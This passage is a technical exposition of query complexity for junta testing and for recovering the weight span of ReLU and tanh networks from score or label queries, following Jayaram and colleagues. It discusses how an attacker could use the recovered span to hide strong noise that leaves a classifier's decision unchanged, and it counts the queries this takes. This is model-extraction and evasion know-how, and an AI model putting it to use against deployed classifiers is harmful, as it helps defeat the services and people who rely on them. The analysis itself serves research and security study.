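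The comparison also depends on what kind of answer a query returns. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) studies learners that receive noisy averages over many inputs, such as gradients of a training loss, instead of single labels. In one example, the real-valued output is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, where each input is 1 or −1 and the learner does not know which four of the d inputs appear. With the squared loss, an adaptive learner finds the first input, then the one that appears in a product with it, and so on, using on the order of d queries. A non-adaptive learner has to cover combinations of four inputs, which takes on the order of d⁴ queries. With the absolute error as the loss, on the order of d queries are enough for either learner.

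### Testing whether only k inputs matter

A user may want to know only whether a function is a k-junta. Chen, Servedio and colleagues (2017), in *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing*, require a tester to accept every k-junta with probability at least 5/6. The tester must reject, with the same probability, any function that differs from every k-junta on at least a fraction ε of all inputs. It may give either answer for any other function.

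The number of queries need not depend on n. A tester can randomly assign the inputs to on the order of k² blocks, so that different relevant inputs probably fall into different blocks. It then compares the labels of pairs of random queries. When the labels differ, bisection over the blocks takes on the order of log k steps to find one that contains a relevant input. In later pairs, the tester gives both queries the same values on the blocks already found. It rejects the function if it finds more than k such blocks.

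Blais's adaptive tester uses on the order of k·log k + k/ε queries. According to *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (2026), Sağlam proved that even adaptive testers need on the order of k·log k queries. Blais's non-adaptive tester uses k^(3/2)/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, and Chen, Servedio and colleagues proved that no non-adaptive tester can do substantially better. For constant ε, adaptivity therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of about √k, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about tenfold when k = 100.

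The proof uses functions with a large group of address inputs, whose values select one of a huge number of small random functions. Each small function depends on a few inputs from a second, hidden group. The tester must determine whether the hidden group makes up half of the remaining inputs or slightly more, with an excess of order log n/√n. Detecting this excess requires checking nearly n inputs for membership in the hidden group. A small function involves any given member with probability only ε/√n, so each check takes about √n/ε queries. The total is n^(3/2)/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, and k is proportional to n in these functions.

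Changing many inputs at once does not help a non-adaptive tester, because two queries that differ in more than a few inputs probably also differ in an address input, in which case their labels come from unrelated small functions. An adaptive tester can identify the address inputs first and hold them constant.

All these bounds assume that every input is equally likely. If the tester must instead measure disagreement under an unknown distribution that it can only sample, adaptivity gives an exponential advantage for the same functions. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* lists a lower bound of order 2^(k/3) for non-adaptive testers and an adaptive tester by Bshouty that needs about k·log k/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors in 1/ε.

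Allowing for noise makes testing much harder, even with adaptive queries. In tolerant testing, the tester must also accept functions that are close to a k-junta. *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) cites an adaptive method by Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer as the best known for estimating the distance to a k-junta. The number of queries this method makes is 2 raised to a power of about √(k/ε).

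### Functions of k unknown directions

A thresholded network τ(σ(Ax)) usually depends on all n inputs, but only through the k numbers in Ax. De, Mossel and Neeman (2018), in *Is your function low-dimensional?*, call such a function a linear k-junta. They give a non-adaptive tester for real-valued inputs, with closeness measured under the standard Gaussian distribution. The number of queries is polynomial in k, 1/ε and the surface area s of the decision boundary, and does not depend on n.

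The surface area s measures how much boundary lies where Gaussian inputs are common. It is the probability that an input falls outside the region labelled 1 but within distance h of it, divided by h, in the limit as h goes to zero. A flat boundary through the origin has surface area 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. If the label depends only on the signs of k linear classifiers, s is at most of order k.

The tester first checks that the surface area is not too large, then estimates how many dimensions the gradients span. The label's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the tester uses a smoothed classifier, whose value at a point y is the average label of random inputs around y. Smoothing spreads the gradient from the boundary over a wider region. The gradient still lies in the span of A, because moving perpendicular to that span changes none of the labels being averaged.

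Writing down a gradient would take n numbers, and estimating them would take a number of queries that grows with n. De and colleagues avoid this by estimating only the inner products of gradients at pairs of points y₁ and y₂:

1. Choose a random direction x.
2. Choose a random input near y₁, move it a short way along x, and record the difference between the two labels.
3. Do the same near y₂, using the same x.
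4. Multiply the two differences, repeat with new random choices, and average the products.

The average, suitably scaled, approximates the inner product because the mean of (u·x)(v·x) over Gaussian directions x is u·v. Each repetition takes four queries, and the number of repetitions depends on the required accuracy, not on n.

The inner products of the gradients at r random points form an r-by-r matrix. If the classifier is a linear k-junta, the gradients span at most k dimensions, so the matrix's (k+1)-th largest singular value is zero. If the classifier has an acceptable surface area but is far from every linear k-junta, that singular value is at least ε²/8 with high probability. The tester accepts if its estimate of the singular value is at most ε²/16.

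The proof uses on the order of k·s²/ε⁷ points. With k = s = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is ten million points, ignoring constant factors, and the tester must compute an inner product for every pair. The theorem shows that the number of points need not grow with n, but this version of the tester is far from practical.

Some bound on the surface area is unavoidable. Suppose a classifier divides a band of the plane into about s thin parallel strips, in a random direction, and gives each strip a random label. This classifier depends on one direction. Swapping the labels on one side of a line drawn across the strips makes it depend on two. A tester can detect the difference only with two queries in the same strip, on opposite sides of the line. Few pairs of queries meet both conditions, because queries that are far apart almost never share a strip and queries that are close together almost never lie on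 opposite sides of the line. De and colleagues prove that a non-adaptive tester needs at least s^(1/10) queries.

*Robust testing of low-dimensional functions* (De, Mossel and Neeman, 2020) gives a lower bound of only order log s for adaptive testers. This follows from the non-adaptive bound because 2^q − 1 fixed queries can replace q adaptive ones. The two bounds leave open the possibility of an exponential saving from adaptivity on classifiers with very intricate boundaries.

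The 2020 paper mainly concerns noise. A trained network may depend strongly on a few directions and weakly on many others, and an exact test would then reject it. The newer tester distinguishes classifiers within distance c₁ of some linear k-junta with surface area at most s from those at least c₂ away from every such junta. It is also non-adaptive and uses k^poly(s/ε) queries, where ε = c₂ − c₁ and poly is a polynomial. For fixed s and ε, the number of queries is polynomial in k.

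A yes from either tester shows that k directions are enough, or nearly enough, to determine the label. An attacker learns little from this if the architecture is known and its first layer has k neurons. The result is more useful when the architecture is unknown, or when the network may effectively use fewer directions than it has neurons.

De and colleagues can also recover how the label depends on the k directions, up to a rotation. The user might learn, for example, that the classifier returns 1 when two perpendicular components of the input are both positive, but not which combinations of pixels make up those components. The 2018 method needs (s·k/ε)^O(k) queries, and the 2018 paper claimed that exponential growth in k was unavoidable. De and colleagues corrected this in 2020 with a method that needs k^poly(s/ε) queries.

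Neither method can output the directions themselves, because specifying even one direction in n dimensions takes at least on the order of n bits and each label supplies at most one bit. An attacker who wants to hide noise in the directions that a network ignores needs the span itself, so the number of queries must grow with n.

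## A ReLU network with real-valued output: recovering half the span from fixed queries

Jayaram and colleagues first show how to recover the span of A when the user sees the score. The network is then M(x) = σ(Ax), without the threshold τ, and all its neurons are ReLUs.

Statisticians call a function that depends on its input x only through Ax a multi-index model. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, review methods for estimating the span from data, including a family that looks for the subspace the gradients span. A user who can choose the inputs can measure those gradients directly.

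### Measuring gradients

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient stays constant until some neuron switches on or off. A random Gaussian point lies exactly on an activation boundary, where a neuron switches, with probability zero. Small enough steps around the point therefore stay within one linear piece, and the slopes they give are exact. Algorithm 1 of Jayaram and colleagues works as follows:

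1. Draw r random points from the standard Gaussian distribution.
2. Query each point, together with the n inputs that differ from it by a small amount h in one coordinate.
3. Subtract the score at the point from each of the n other scores and divide by h. The results are the n entries of the gradient.
4. Return the span of the r gradients.

Each gradient takes n + 1 queries, or 785 for a 784-pixel image. The user can choose all the points and the step h in advance, so the method is non-adaptive.

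Suppose A has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), as in the earlier example, and the score is max(z₁, 0) + 2·max(z₂, 0), where z₁ and z₂ are the entries of Ax. At x = (1, 2, −1), z₁ = 3 and z₂ = 1, so both neurons are active and the score is 5. Increasing the second coordinate by 0.01 raises the score to 5.03, so the slope in that coordinate is 3. The slopes in the first and third coordinates are 1 and 2, so the gradient is (1, 3, 2). At x = (2, −1, 0.5), only the first neuron is active and the gradient is (1, 1, 0). The two gradients span the same plane as the rows of A.

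If the steps are small enough, every direction the algorithm returns lies in the span of A, because every gradient does, so its only possible error is to return too few directions.

Someone who can't choose the inputs can fit a smooth function to random examples and use its gradients instead. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that one such method finds the right subspace. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) cites a result that on the order of n random examples are enough to recover the subspace efficiently for almost all common multi-index models. Jayaram and colleagues' theorem is about deep ReLU networks, whose later layers may have arbitrary weights if two assumptions hold.

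### What the theorem assumes

Random points can miss the parts of the input space where a network has a nonzero gradient. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives an example with a single input and three ReLU neurons. The neurons cancel each other everywhere except on an interval of width w, where the score forms a small bump. If w = 0.001, a Gaussian point falls on the bump with probability at most 0.0004, so it takes at least 2,500 random points on average to find a nonzero gradient.

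The theorem of Jayaram and colleagues excludes such networks. Call the set of first-layer neurons that are active at an input its activation pattern. With k neurons there are 2^k possible patterns. In the form in which the proof uses them, the two assumptions are:

- **Spread.** A random Gaussian input produces each non-empty activation pattern, together with a nonzero gradient, with probability at least γ/2^k. The number γ is at most about 1, and a larger γ means that the patterns are more evenly spread.
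- **No cancellation.** Whenever the gradient is nonzero, every active first-layer neuron contributes to it. The effects that a neuron has through different paths in the later layers never add up to exactly zero.

If the rows of A are perpendicular and the first layer has no biases, all 2^k patterns are equally likely, and γ depends only on how often the later layers block the signal. Nearly parallel rows make γ small. For example, suppose two rows form an angle of 1°. Half of all patterns have exactly one of the two neurons active, but only one Gaussian input in 180 produces such a pattern, so γ is at most 1/90.

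Exact cancellation is unlikely when the weights vary continuously, since an arbitrarily small random change to the weights almost surely removes it. Rounded weights, or weights set to zero to save memory, can violate the assumption.

Under these assumptions, Jayaram and colleagues prove that on the order of

k·n·log(k/δ)/γ

queries yield at least k/2 linearly independent vectors in the span of A with probability at least 1 − δ. The computing time is polynomial as well. The factor n is the cost of one gradient, and the rest is the number of random points.

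### Why a random activation pattern adds a dimension

Each gradient has the form c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ. Since the rows aᵢ are linearly independent, any set of gradients spans a space of the same dimension as the span of their coefficient vectors (c₁, …, cₖ). We can therefore find this dimension from the coefficient vectors alone, without using the n input coordinates.

An inactive neuron has coefficient zero, and by the no-cancellation assumption an active neuron has a nonzero coefficient whenever the gradient is nonzero. The positions of the zeros therefore show exactly which neurons are active. If the coefficient vectors found so far span a subspace V that contains no vector with a given pattern of zeros, a gradient with that pattern must add a dimension.

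Suppose k = 3 and the first two coefficient vectors are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Their linear combinations have the form (s, 2s + t, t). If a nonzero combination has one entry equal to zero, its other two entries are nonzero. V therefore contains no vector with exactly one nonzero entry, so any input that activates a single neuron and gives a nonzero gradient will complete the span.

Lemma 3.3 of the paper extends this observation to large k. It shows that if V has at most k/2 dimensions, it can contain vectors for only a small fraction of the patterns in which at most half the neurons are active. The lemma relies on a theorem about zeros of polynomials. Rónyai, Babai and Ganapathy (2001), in *On the number of zero-patterns of a sequence of polynomials*, proved the original version, and Hall, Hogben and colleagues (2016), in *Expected values of parameters associated with the minimum rank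 of a graph*, adapted it to patterns with few nonzero entries. For a subspace V of dimension r, the argument runs as follows:

1. Choose a basis of V, so that r numbers t₁, …, t_r specify each vector in it. Each of the vector's k entries is then a linear function of these numbers.
2. For every pattern that occurs in V with at most s nonzero entries, multiply together the functions for the entries that are nonzero. This gives one polynomial per pattern, of degree at most s.
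3. Suppose that some combination of these polynomials, with nonzero coefficients, were zero everywhere. Take the pattern in the combination with the fewest nonzero entries, and evaluate the combination at a vector with that pattern. Every other polynomial has a factor that is zero at this vector, but the chosen polynomial does not. The sum would then be nonzero, which is a contradiction.
4. The polynomials are therefore linearly independent. Polynomials of degree at most s in r variables form a space of dimension C(r + s, r), so V contains at most that many of the patterns.

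With r and s both equal to k/2, the bound is C(k, k/2), which is less than 2^k/√k. At least half of all patterns have at most k/2 active neurons. The number of patterns that force a new dimension is therefore at least

2^k/2 − 2^k/√k.

This is at least a quarter of all patterns if √k ≥ 4, so the proof requires k to be at least 16. It needs this condition only because it uses the rounded estimate 2^k/√k. With the exact binomial coefficients, at least a quarter of the patterns remain for every even k.

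For k = 80, 54.4% of all patterns have at most 40 active neurons, and V can contain the vectors for at most 8.9% of all patterns. So more than 45% of patterns add a dimension as long as the gradients found so far span at most 40 dimensions. If γ is close to 1, the algorithm needs at most 88 random points on average to find 40 dimensions, or about 69,000 queries. The logarithm in the theorem allows for longer waits, so that the algorithm finds each new dimension in time with high probability.

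### Why the guarantee stops at half

The proof uses only the positions of the zeros in a coefficient vector, which is too little information once V has more than k/2 dimensions. For any choice of r − 1 entries, an r-dimensional subspace in general position contains a vector that is zero at exactly those entries. Such a subspace contains a vector for every pattern with at least k − r + 1 active neurons.

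With k = 80 and r = 48, that covers about 95% of all patterns. With r = 60, fewer than one pattern in 100,000 still guarantees a new dimension. A gradient whose pattern occurs in V may still lie outside V, because its coefficients may differ from those of the matching vector in V. Whether this happens depends on the weights of the later layers, and the theorem assumes very little about them.

A sharper count would extend this argument slightly. Rónyai and colleagues prove that an r-dimensional subspace contains at most C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, r) patterns. For k = 80 and r = 44, at least about 16% of the patterns therefore lie outside the subspace, so the algorithm should find a few more than 40 dimensions without many additional points, but still far fewer than 80.

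For networks with a single hidden layer, Chen, Klivans and Meka give a guarantee that needs neither assumption. Their algorithm divides random lines through the input space into short intervals of equal length and measures the gradient at each midpoint. The difference between two of these gradients reveals the weights of the neurons that switch on or off between the two midpoints. The algorithm then uses linear regression to combine these neurons into a network whose scores are close to the original's on Gaussian inputs. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of inputs and neurons, the bounds on the weights and constants, and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted mean squared error.

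This guarantee concerns the score, so the copy may omit a neuron that hardly affects the score on Gaussian inputs. The span of the copy's weights can then lack a direction that the original uses. That direction may still matter to an attacker who wants to add very strong noise.

### Experiments from 2020

Algorithm 1 did much better than the theorem guarantees in the experiments that Jayaram and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2020. They tested fully connected ReLU networks with 784 inputs and a first weight matrix of rank 80, some with random weights and others trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. For networks of ordinary width, the algorithm recovered all 80 dimensions from fewer than 100 gradient samples in both cases.

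The samples in these experiments are gradients, which Jayaram and colleagues computed by automatic differentiation, using network weights that an outsider does not have. They did the same for a variant they called adaptive, also on ReLU networks. None of the samples was a label query, so the experiments do not measure how many labels anyone would need, and they do not test the paper's algorithm for thresholded networks.

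An outsider who sees the scores could obtain the same gradients by finite differences, using 785 real-valued queries per gradient, or 78,500 for all 100. An adaptive user who measured gradients this way would still need at least 80 of them, or 62,800 queries, because each gradient adds at most one dimension to the recovered span. Adaptivity could therefore save at most a fifth of the queries. When the score is visible, fixed queries are nearly as good as adaptive ones for this task, as they are for the linear models that return confidence values.

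Finite differences may also be less accurate than automatic differentiation. Jayaram and colleagues counted a dimension as recovered if its singular value, which measures how strongly the gradients vary in that direction, exceeded 10⁻⁵ times the largest one. If a service returns scores of about 1 in single precision, each score can have a rounding error of up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. With a step of h = 0.001, the errors in the slopes can then reach about 10⁻⁴, which could hide the weakest dimensions. A larger step reduces the rounding error but makes it more likely that a neuron switches within the step. Higher precision avoids the problem, if the service provides it.

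Recovery was incomplete when the later layers had only a few neurons, and it worsened as the networks became narrower and deeper. A likely cause is that thin layers often block the gradient. When every neuron in a layer is inactive, the layers before it don't affect the score. If each neuron were inactive for half of all inputs, independently of the others, a layer of three would be entirely inactive for one input in eight, but a layer of 80 almost never would be. Some neurons in thin networks also never become active. A neuron that receives three ReLU outputs and has no positive constant stays off for all inputs if its three weights are negative, which happens to one such neuron in eight when the signs are random.

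Jayaram and colleagues describe such thin layers as unrealistic. Their results on wider networks suggest that the limit of k/2 comes from the proof and that the queries usually recover the whole span for ordinary networks. All the experiments used the same first-layer dimensions, so they do not establish this for much larger models.

### Adding noise in the null space

Jayaram and colleagues hid their digits with Gaussian noise in the null space of A, the directions perpendicular to the span. One way to make such noise is to draw a random value for every pixel and subtract the part that lies in the recovered span. With 80 relevant directions out of 784, this removes about 10% of the noise's squared length on average, so the rest can still cover the picture.

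Recovering half the span would not be enough for this attack. If the attacker knew only 40 of the 80 directions, random noise perpendicular to those 40 would have about 5% of its squared length in the unknown directions, so strong noise would change the decision, though weak noise might not. The attack therefore depends on the full recovery found in the experiments, which the theorem does not guarantee.

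### The same queries after a threshold

If the network returns only a label, nearly all the finite differences in Algorithm 1 become zero. For example, in a linear classifier with 784 inputs and a weight vector w of length 1, the label differs between a Gaussian point and its neighbour at distance h along coordinate j with probability of about 0.4·h·|wⱼ|. The absolute weights add up to at most 28, so the expected number of label changes in a batch of 100 points with h = 10⁻⁶ is at most about 0.001. Such a batch uses 78,500 queries and would give 100 zero vectors in at least 99.8% of cases.

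Deep networks behave similarly. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, study networks with random weights, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. They prove that a segment of length r starting at a given input x crosses the decision boundary with probability at most δ if

r ≤ π·‖x‖·δ/(2 + π),

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. This form applies when the layers before the final fully connected part do not reduce the number of image positions. A Gaussian input with 784 coordinates has length of about 28, so a step of 10⁻⁶ changes the label with probability at most 6 × 10⁻⁸. For all 78,400 steps in a batch of 100 gradients, the chance of even one change is below 0.5%.

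The infinite-width limit does not strictly apply to a first layer of 80 neurons, but De Palma and colleagues also measured how far inputs lie from the boundary in actual networks. Training on MNIST hardly changed these distances. Training on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, reduced them to roughly a third, which would make label changes more common but still rare at such small steps.

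Even in the rare cases where the label changed, the result would not be a usable gradient. The difference divided by h would be 1,000,000 or −1,000,000 in each coordinate where the label changed and zero in the others. These values show which steps crossed the boundary but not how fast the score changed in each direction. The vector they form usually lies outside the span of A, so the algorithm would no longer be protected against wrong directions. Reducing h would make label changes rarer and the false slopes larger.

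Querying at much larger steps and averaging the labels can avoid this problem. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) estimates gradients of a smoothed version of the label, which De, Mossel and Neeman also use in their tester. The method keeps only the directions in which these gradients are large on average, then uses random examples to learn how the label depends on those directions. It works even if an adversary has chosen some of the labels. For functions that depend on k directions and have bounded surface area, its running time is a polynomial in n times k raised to a power that depends on the required accuracy.

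These methods aim to produce a copy that makes almost as few errors as the best function of the assumed kind. They may discard a direction that rarely affects the label, because leaving it out adds little error. Recovering every direction from labels requires inputs on or very near the decision boundary, where a small step can change the label.

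## A thresholded network with differentiable activations: recovering the full span adaptively

Jayaram and colleagues' second algorithm uses bisection to find such inputs. It applies to networks of the form M(x) = τ(σ(Ax)) with smooth activations, such as tanh, instead of ReLUs. It needs only labels and recovers all k dimensions of the span of A, while Algorithm 1 is guaranteed to recover only half. However, the directions it returns are approximate, whereas those from Algorithm 1 lie exactly in the span.

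### One direction at a time

Algorithm 2 builds up a subspace V, which is empty at the start. Each pass adds one direction to V, and before every query the algorithm removes the part of the input that lies in V. A pass works as follows:

1. Query random Gaussian inputs until one, y, receives the label 1.
2. Bisect between y and the origin to find an input x just inside the region with label 1.
3. Choose n directions u₁, …, uₙ. Each points from x almost straight back towards the origin, with a tiny random tilt.
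4. For each direction, bisect to find the multiple cᵢ at which x + cᵢuᵢ leaves the region.
5. Find the vector v whose inner product with each uᵢ is 1/cᵢ, and add v to V.

After k passes, V is the estimate of the span.

The numbers 1/cᵢ give a gradient because the score is almost linear over a short distance. Let s be the small amount by which the score at x exceeds the threshold. Moving from x by cᵢuᵢ changes the score by about cᵢ times the inner product of the gradient with uᵢ. The label changes when the score has fallen by s, so

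gradient · uᵢ ≈ −s/cᵢ.

The user does not know s, but s is the same in all n equations, so solving them with 1/cᵢ on the right-hand side gives the gradient divided by −s. This vector has the gradient's direction up to sign.

Suppose there are two inputs, u₁ = (−1, 0) and u₂ = (−1, −0.5), and the searches find c₁ = 0.0005 and c₂ = 0.0004. Solving −v₁ = 2,000 and −v₁ − 0.5v₂ = 2,500 gives v = (−2,000, −1,000), so the boundary normal is parallel to (2, 1). The gradient would be (2, 1) if s were 0.001 and (4, 2) if s were 0.002, and we cannot tell which from the labels.

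Without the tilts, all n equations would be the same. If the directions were chosen without regard to x, many would lead deeper into the region with label 1, where bisection may not find a label change. The algorithm stays close to the direction of the origin because the score falls that way.

Removing each input's component in V ensures that every pass finds a new direction, because it also removes the component in V from the gradient of the score. If V lies in the span of A, the rest of the gradient also lies in that span and is perpendicular to V. In the earlier example, A had rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the first pass finds (1, 1, 0) and the gradient at the next boundary point is (1, 3, 2), the second pass measures (1, 3, 2) − 2·(1, 1, 0) = (−1, 1, 2). This vector is perpendicular to (1, 1, 0) and equals twice the second row minus the first.

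The projection also limits the effect of measurement errors by making the vectors from Algorithm 2 almost perpendicular to one another. If two vectors were nearly parallel, a small error in either could turn the plane they span by a large angle. Jayaram and colleagues show that if each vector has an error of at most ε relative to its length, the error anywhere in the final subspace is at most on the order of √n·ε.

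### What Theorem 4.3 guarantees

Theorem 4.3 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Algorithm 2 returns a k-dimensional subspace V such that every vector x in V satisfies

‖P x‖ ≥ (1 − ε)·‖x‖,

where P is the projection onto the span of A. The number of queries and the running time are at most polynomial in N. This N is itself an unspecified polynomial in n, k, 1/γ, log(1/η), log(1/ε), log(1/δ) and the logarithms of constants that describe the layers. The numbers γ and η come from the assumptions below. The theorem thus shows that label queries can recover the span in polynomial time, but it does not say how many queries a particular network takes.

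The ratio ‖P x‖/‖x‖ is the cosine of the angle between x and the span, so for small ε the angle is at most about √(2ε). With ε = 10⁻¹², that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ radians. An attacker who adds noise of length 1,000 perpendicular to V would change the part of the input that the network uses by at most 0.0014. Higher accuracy requires only a small increase in N, because N depends only on the logarithm of 1/ε.

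Some error is unavoidable because steps must be finite, and a curved function's slope over a finite distance differs from its slope at a point.

### The four assumptions

The theorem requires the following:

- **Smoothness and zero at zero.** Each activation φ is twice differentiable, and φ(0) = 0.
- **Bounded derivatives.** The first and second derivatives of each activation stay below a known limit.
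- **Positive inputs.** For every subspace V with fewer than k dimensions, a Gaussian input receives the label 1 with probability at least γ after the user removes its part in V.
- **Sufficient slope.** For every such V, with probability at least γ, the input receives the label 1 and the score changes at a rate of at least η wherever the line from the origin through that input crosses the threshold.

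Because φ(0) = 0 and these networks have no biases, the network outputs 0 at the origin. This score is below the threshold of 1, so the origin has label 0. The input y has label 1, and the score is continuous, so it must equal 1 somewhere between the origin and y. Bisection can therefore start from that interval, and the user does not have to search for an input with label 0. The origin works in every pass because removing its part in V leaves it unchanged.

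The function φ(0) = 0 condition holds for tanh and for GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of ReLU that many transformers use. It fails for the sigmoid, which equals 1/2 at zero. In a network with sigmoids or biases, a user can still bisect between any two inputs with different labels, but projecting those inputs may change their labels, so the user may need to find a new pair in each pass.

The derivative bounds limit how steep the score can be and how quickly its gradient can change. The bounds for individual layers multiply, so the bound for the whole network can grow exponentially with depth. This growth is acceptable because N depends on the layer constants only through their logarithms. Jayaram and colleagues add that the bounds need to hold only within a ball whose radius is polynomial in n.

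The positive-inputs assumption keeps the search for y short, at about 1/γ queries on average. It also excludes networks whose boundary doesn't reveal the full span. Suppose the label doesn't depend on some direction v in the span, and let V be the (k − 1)-dimensional subspace of the span perpendicular to v. Once the user removes V, the remaining inputs differ only along v and in directions perpendicular to the span. Neither affects the label, so every remaining input has the same label as the origin, which is 0, and the assumption fails because none is positive.

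For ReLU networks, Jayaram and colleagues had to count activation patterns to show that the gradients span enough dimensions. Here, the positive-inputs assumption replaces that argument. As long as an input with label 1 exists after each projection, the algorithm can reach the boundary again and find a new direction there.

The slope assumption excludes crossings at which the gradient vanishes. For example, if the score at a fraction t of the way from the origin to y is 1 + (t − 1)³, it starts at 0 and crosses the threshold at t = 1 with slope zero. Increasing t by 0.001 from there raises the score by only 10⁻⁹, so a linear approximation is useless. Some cᵢ is then usually much larger than it should be, and the algorithm discards x and starts the pass again, which takes on the order of 1/γ attempts on average. The slope η can be exponentially small, because N depends on η only through log(1/η).

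### What differentiability contributes

Bisection needs only a continuous score, but differentiability matters when the user combines n crossings into one normal. The crossings lie at different points of the boundary, and the linear equations treat them as points on a single flat surface. This is approximately true when the crossings are close together, because a smooth boundary is almost flat over a small enough region.

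The remaining error is easy to work out in two dimensions. Suppose the boundary has curvature κ, so that it bends like a circle of radius 1/κ. At a sideways distance h from a boundary point, it has moved away from its tangent by about κh²/2. Suppose also that bisection locates the boundary to within p. The line through the two boundary points then has a slope error of at most

(κh²/2 + p)/h = κh/2 + p/h,

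which for small errors is also the error in the normal's angle, in radians. A short distance reduces the first term and a long one reduces the second. The sum is smallest at h = √(2p/κ), where the two terms are equal and add up to √(2κp).

For κ = 1 and p = 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the precision of double-precision numbers near 1, the errors are as follows.

| Sideways distance h | Curvature term κh/2 | Location term p/h | Total error in radians |
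|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The best possible error is therefore about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. In 784 dimensions there are 783 sideways directions. If each contributes an error of this size, the total error in the normal can be √783 ≈ 28 times as large, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷. In single precision, where p is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, the best possible error in one sideways direction is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴.

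A user can reduce the error by locating the boundary at distance h on both sides of the starting point. The boundary bends away from the tangent by nearly the same amount on each side, so the main curvature error cancels. The total error is then about ρh²/6 + p/h, where ρ is the rate at which the curvature changes. For ρ = 1 and the same p, the smallest error is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, at h ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶. This takes about twice as many searches.

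The proof of Theorem 4.3 works on a far smaller scale. Its tilts have size 2^(−N), and each search in step 4 continues until the score is within 2^(−N²)·ε₀² of the threshold, where ε₀ is itself exponentially small. Even if N were only 784, N² would be 614,656, so the searches would need inputs with more than 600,000 binary digits. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so adding 2^(−784) to a coordinate near 1 does not change it. The number of queries stays polynomial because each additional binary digit takes one query, but no ordinary service accepts such inputs or computes its score so precisely.

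The proof uses tiny tilts because the slope η may be very shallow, in which case a larger tilt could turn uᵢ away from the boundary. But tiny tilts make the directions nearly parallel, so the n equations are almost identical and solving them greatly magnifies any error. Each crossing must therefore be located with extreme precision. In practice, a user can try larger tilts and replace any direction in which the label does not change, then aim for a sideways distance near √(2p/κ).

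Differentiability is sufficient for this method but not necessary. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at bends. Within a piece κ is zero, so the error is only p/h, or 10⁻¹² for h = 10⁻⁴. A crossing on a neighbouring piece would make the estimate wrong, but a small enough h avoids this because a random line almost never meets the boundary exactly at a bend. With the bound on second derivatives, Jayaram and colleagues do not have to prove how far away the nearest bend is.

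Label-only attacks on networks without smooth activations confirm this. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies Leaky ReLU, PReLU, HardTanh, ELU and the step function, none of which is twice differentiable everywhere in its usual form. It demonstrates parameter extraction from numerical outputs and from labels. Chen and colleagues' 2026 algebraic attack extracts ReLU networks from labels.

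### A network on which the projection fails

Consider a network with three inputs and the score

σ = tanh z₁ + tanh z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the first two inputs. The third input has no effect, so the span of A is the plane of the first two. The threshold is 1. Because tanh never reaches 1, the label can be 1 only if z₁ and z₂ are both positive. About 15% of Gaussian inputs receive it.

Suppose the first positive input is (1, 1, 1), with a score of 1.52. Bisection towards the origin first tests half of this input, where the score is 0.92 and the label is 0, then three quarters, where the score is 1.27 and the label is 1. It continues until it reaches the boundary at about 0.549 times the input. Both tanh values are 0.5 there, and the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh², so the gradient is (0.75, 0.75, 0).

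At another boundary point, z₁ ≈ 1.099 and z₂ ≈ 0.203, so the tanh values are 0.8 and 0.2 and the gradient is (0.36, 0.96, 0). The two normals are about 24° apart, so they determine the plane well. A user who measures normals at two random boundary points can therefore expect to recover the whole span. With 50 steps per search, this takes about 400 queries, plus about 13 to find two positive inputs.

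Algorithm 2 nevertheless fails on this network. After the first pass, it removes the direction (1, 1, 0) from every input, which leaves inputs of the form (t, −t, r). Their score is tanh t − tanh t = 0, so every further query returns 0, and the algorithm keeps drawing Gaussian inputs without ever finding a positive one.

Starting from a different boundary point would not help. Both components of every normal in this plane are positive, so the perpendicular direction has one positive and one negative component. Once the algorithm has removed the normal, z₁ and z₂ cannot both be positive, so the score stays below 1. The network satisfies the conditions on the activations but violates the positive-inputs assumption, even though its boundary reveals the entire span.

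This assumption is therefore stronger than the task requires. Along every line through the origin in the span, the score must reach the threshold on at least one side of the origin. A network that detects whether several features are all present may well violate this condition.

### Counting queries and rounds

Algorithm 2 is adaptive in two ways. Within a pass, each bisection step depends on the previous label. The inputs for each later pass also depend on the directions already found, because the algorithm removes those directions.

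Suppose a network has n = 784 inputs and k = 80 first-layer neurons, and every search takes 50 steps, which narrows the interval by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Each pass consists of one search towards the origin and 784 searches along the tilted directions, or 785 × 50 = 39,250 queries. Eighty passes take 3.14 million queries.

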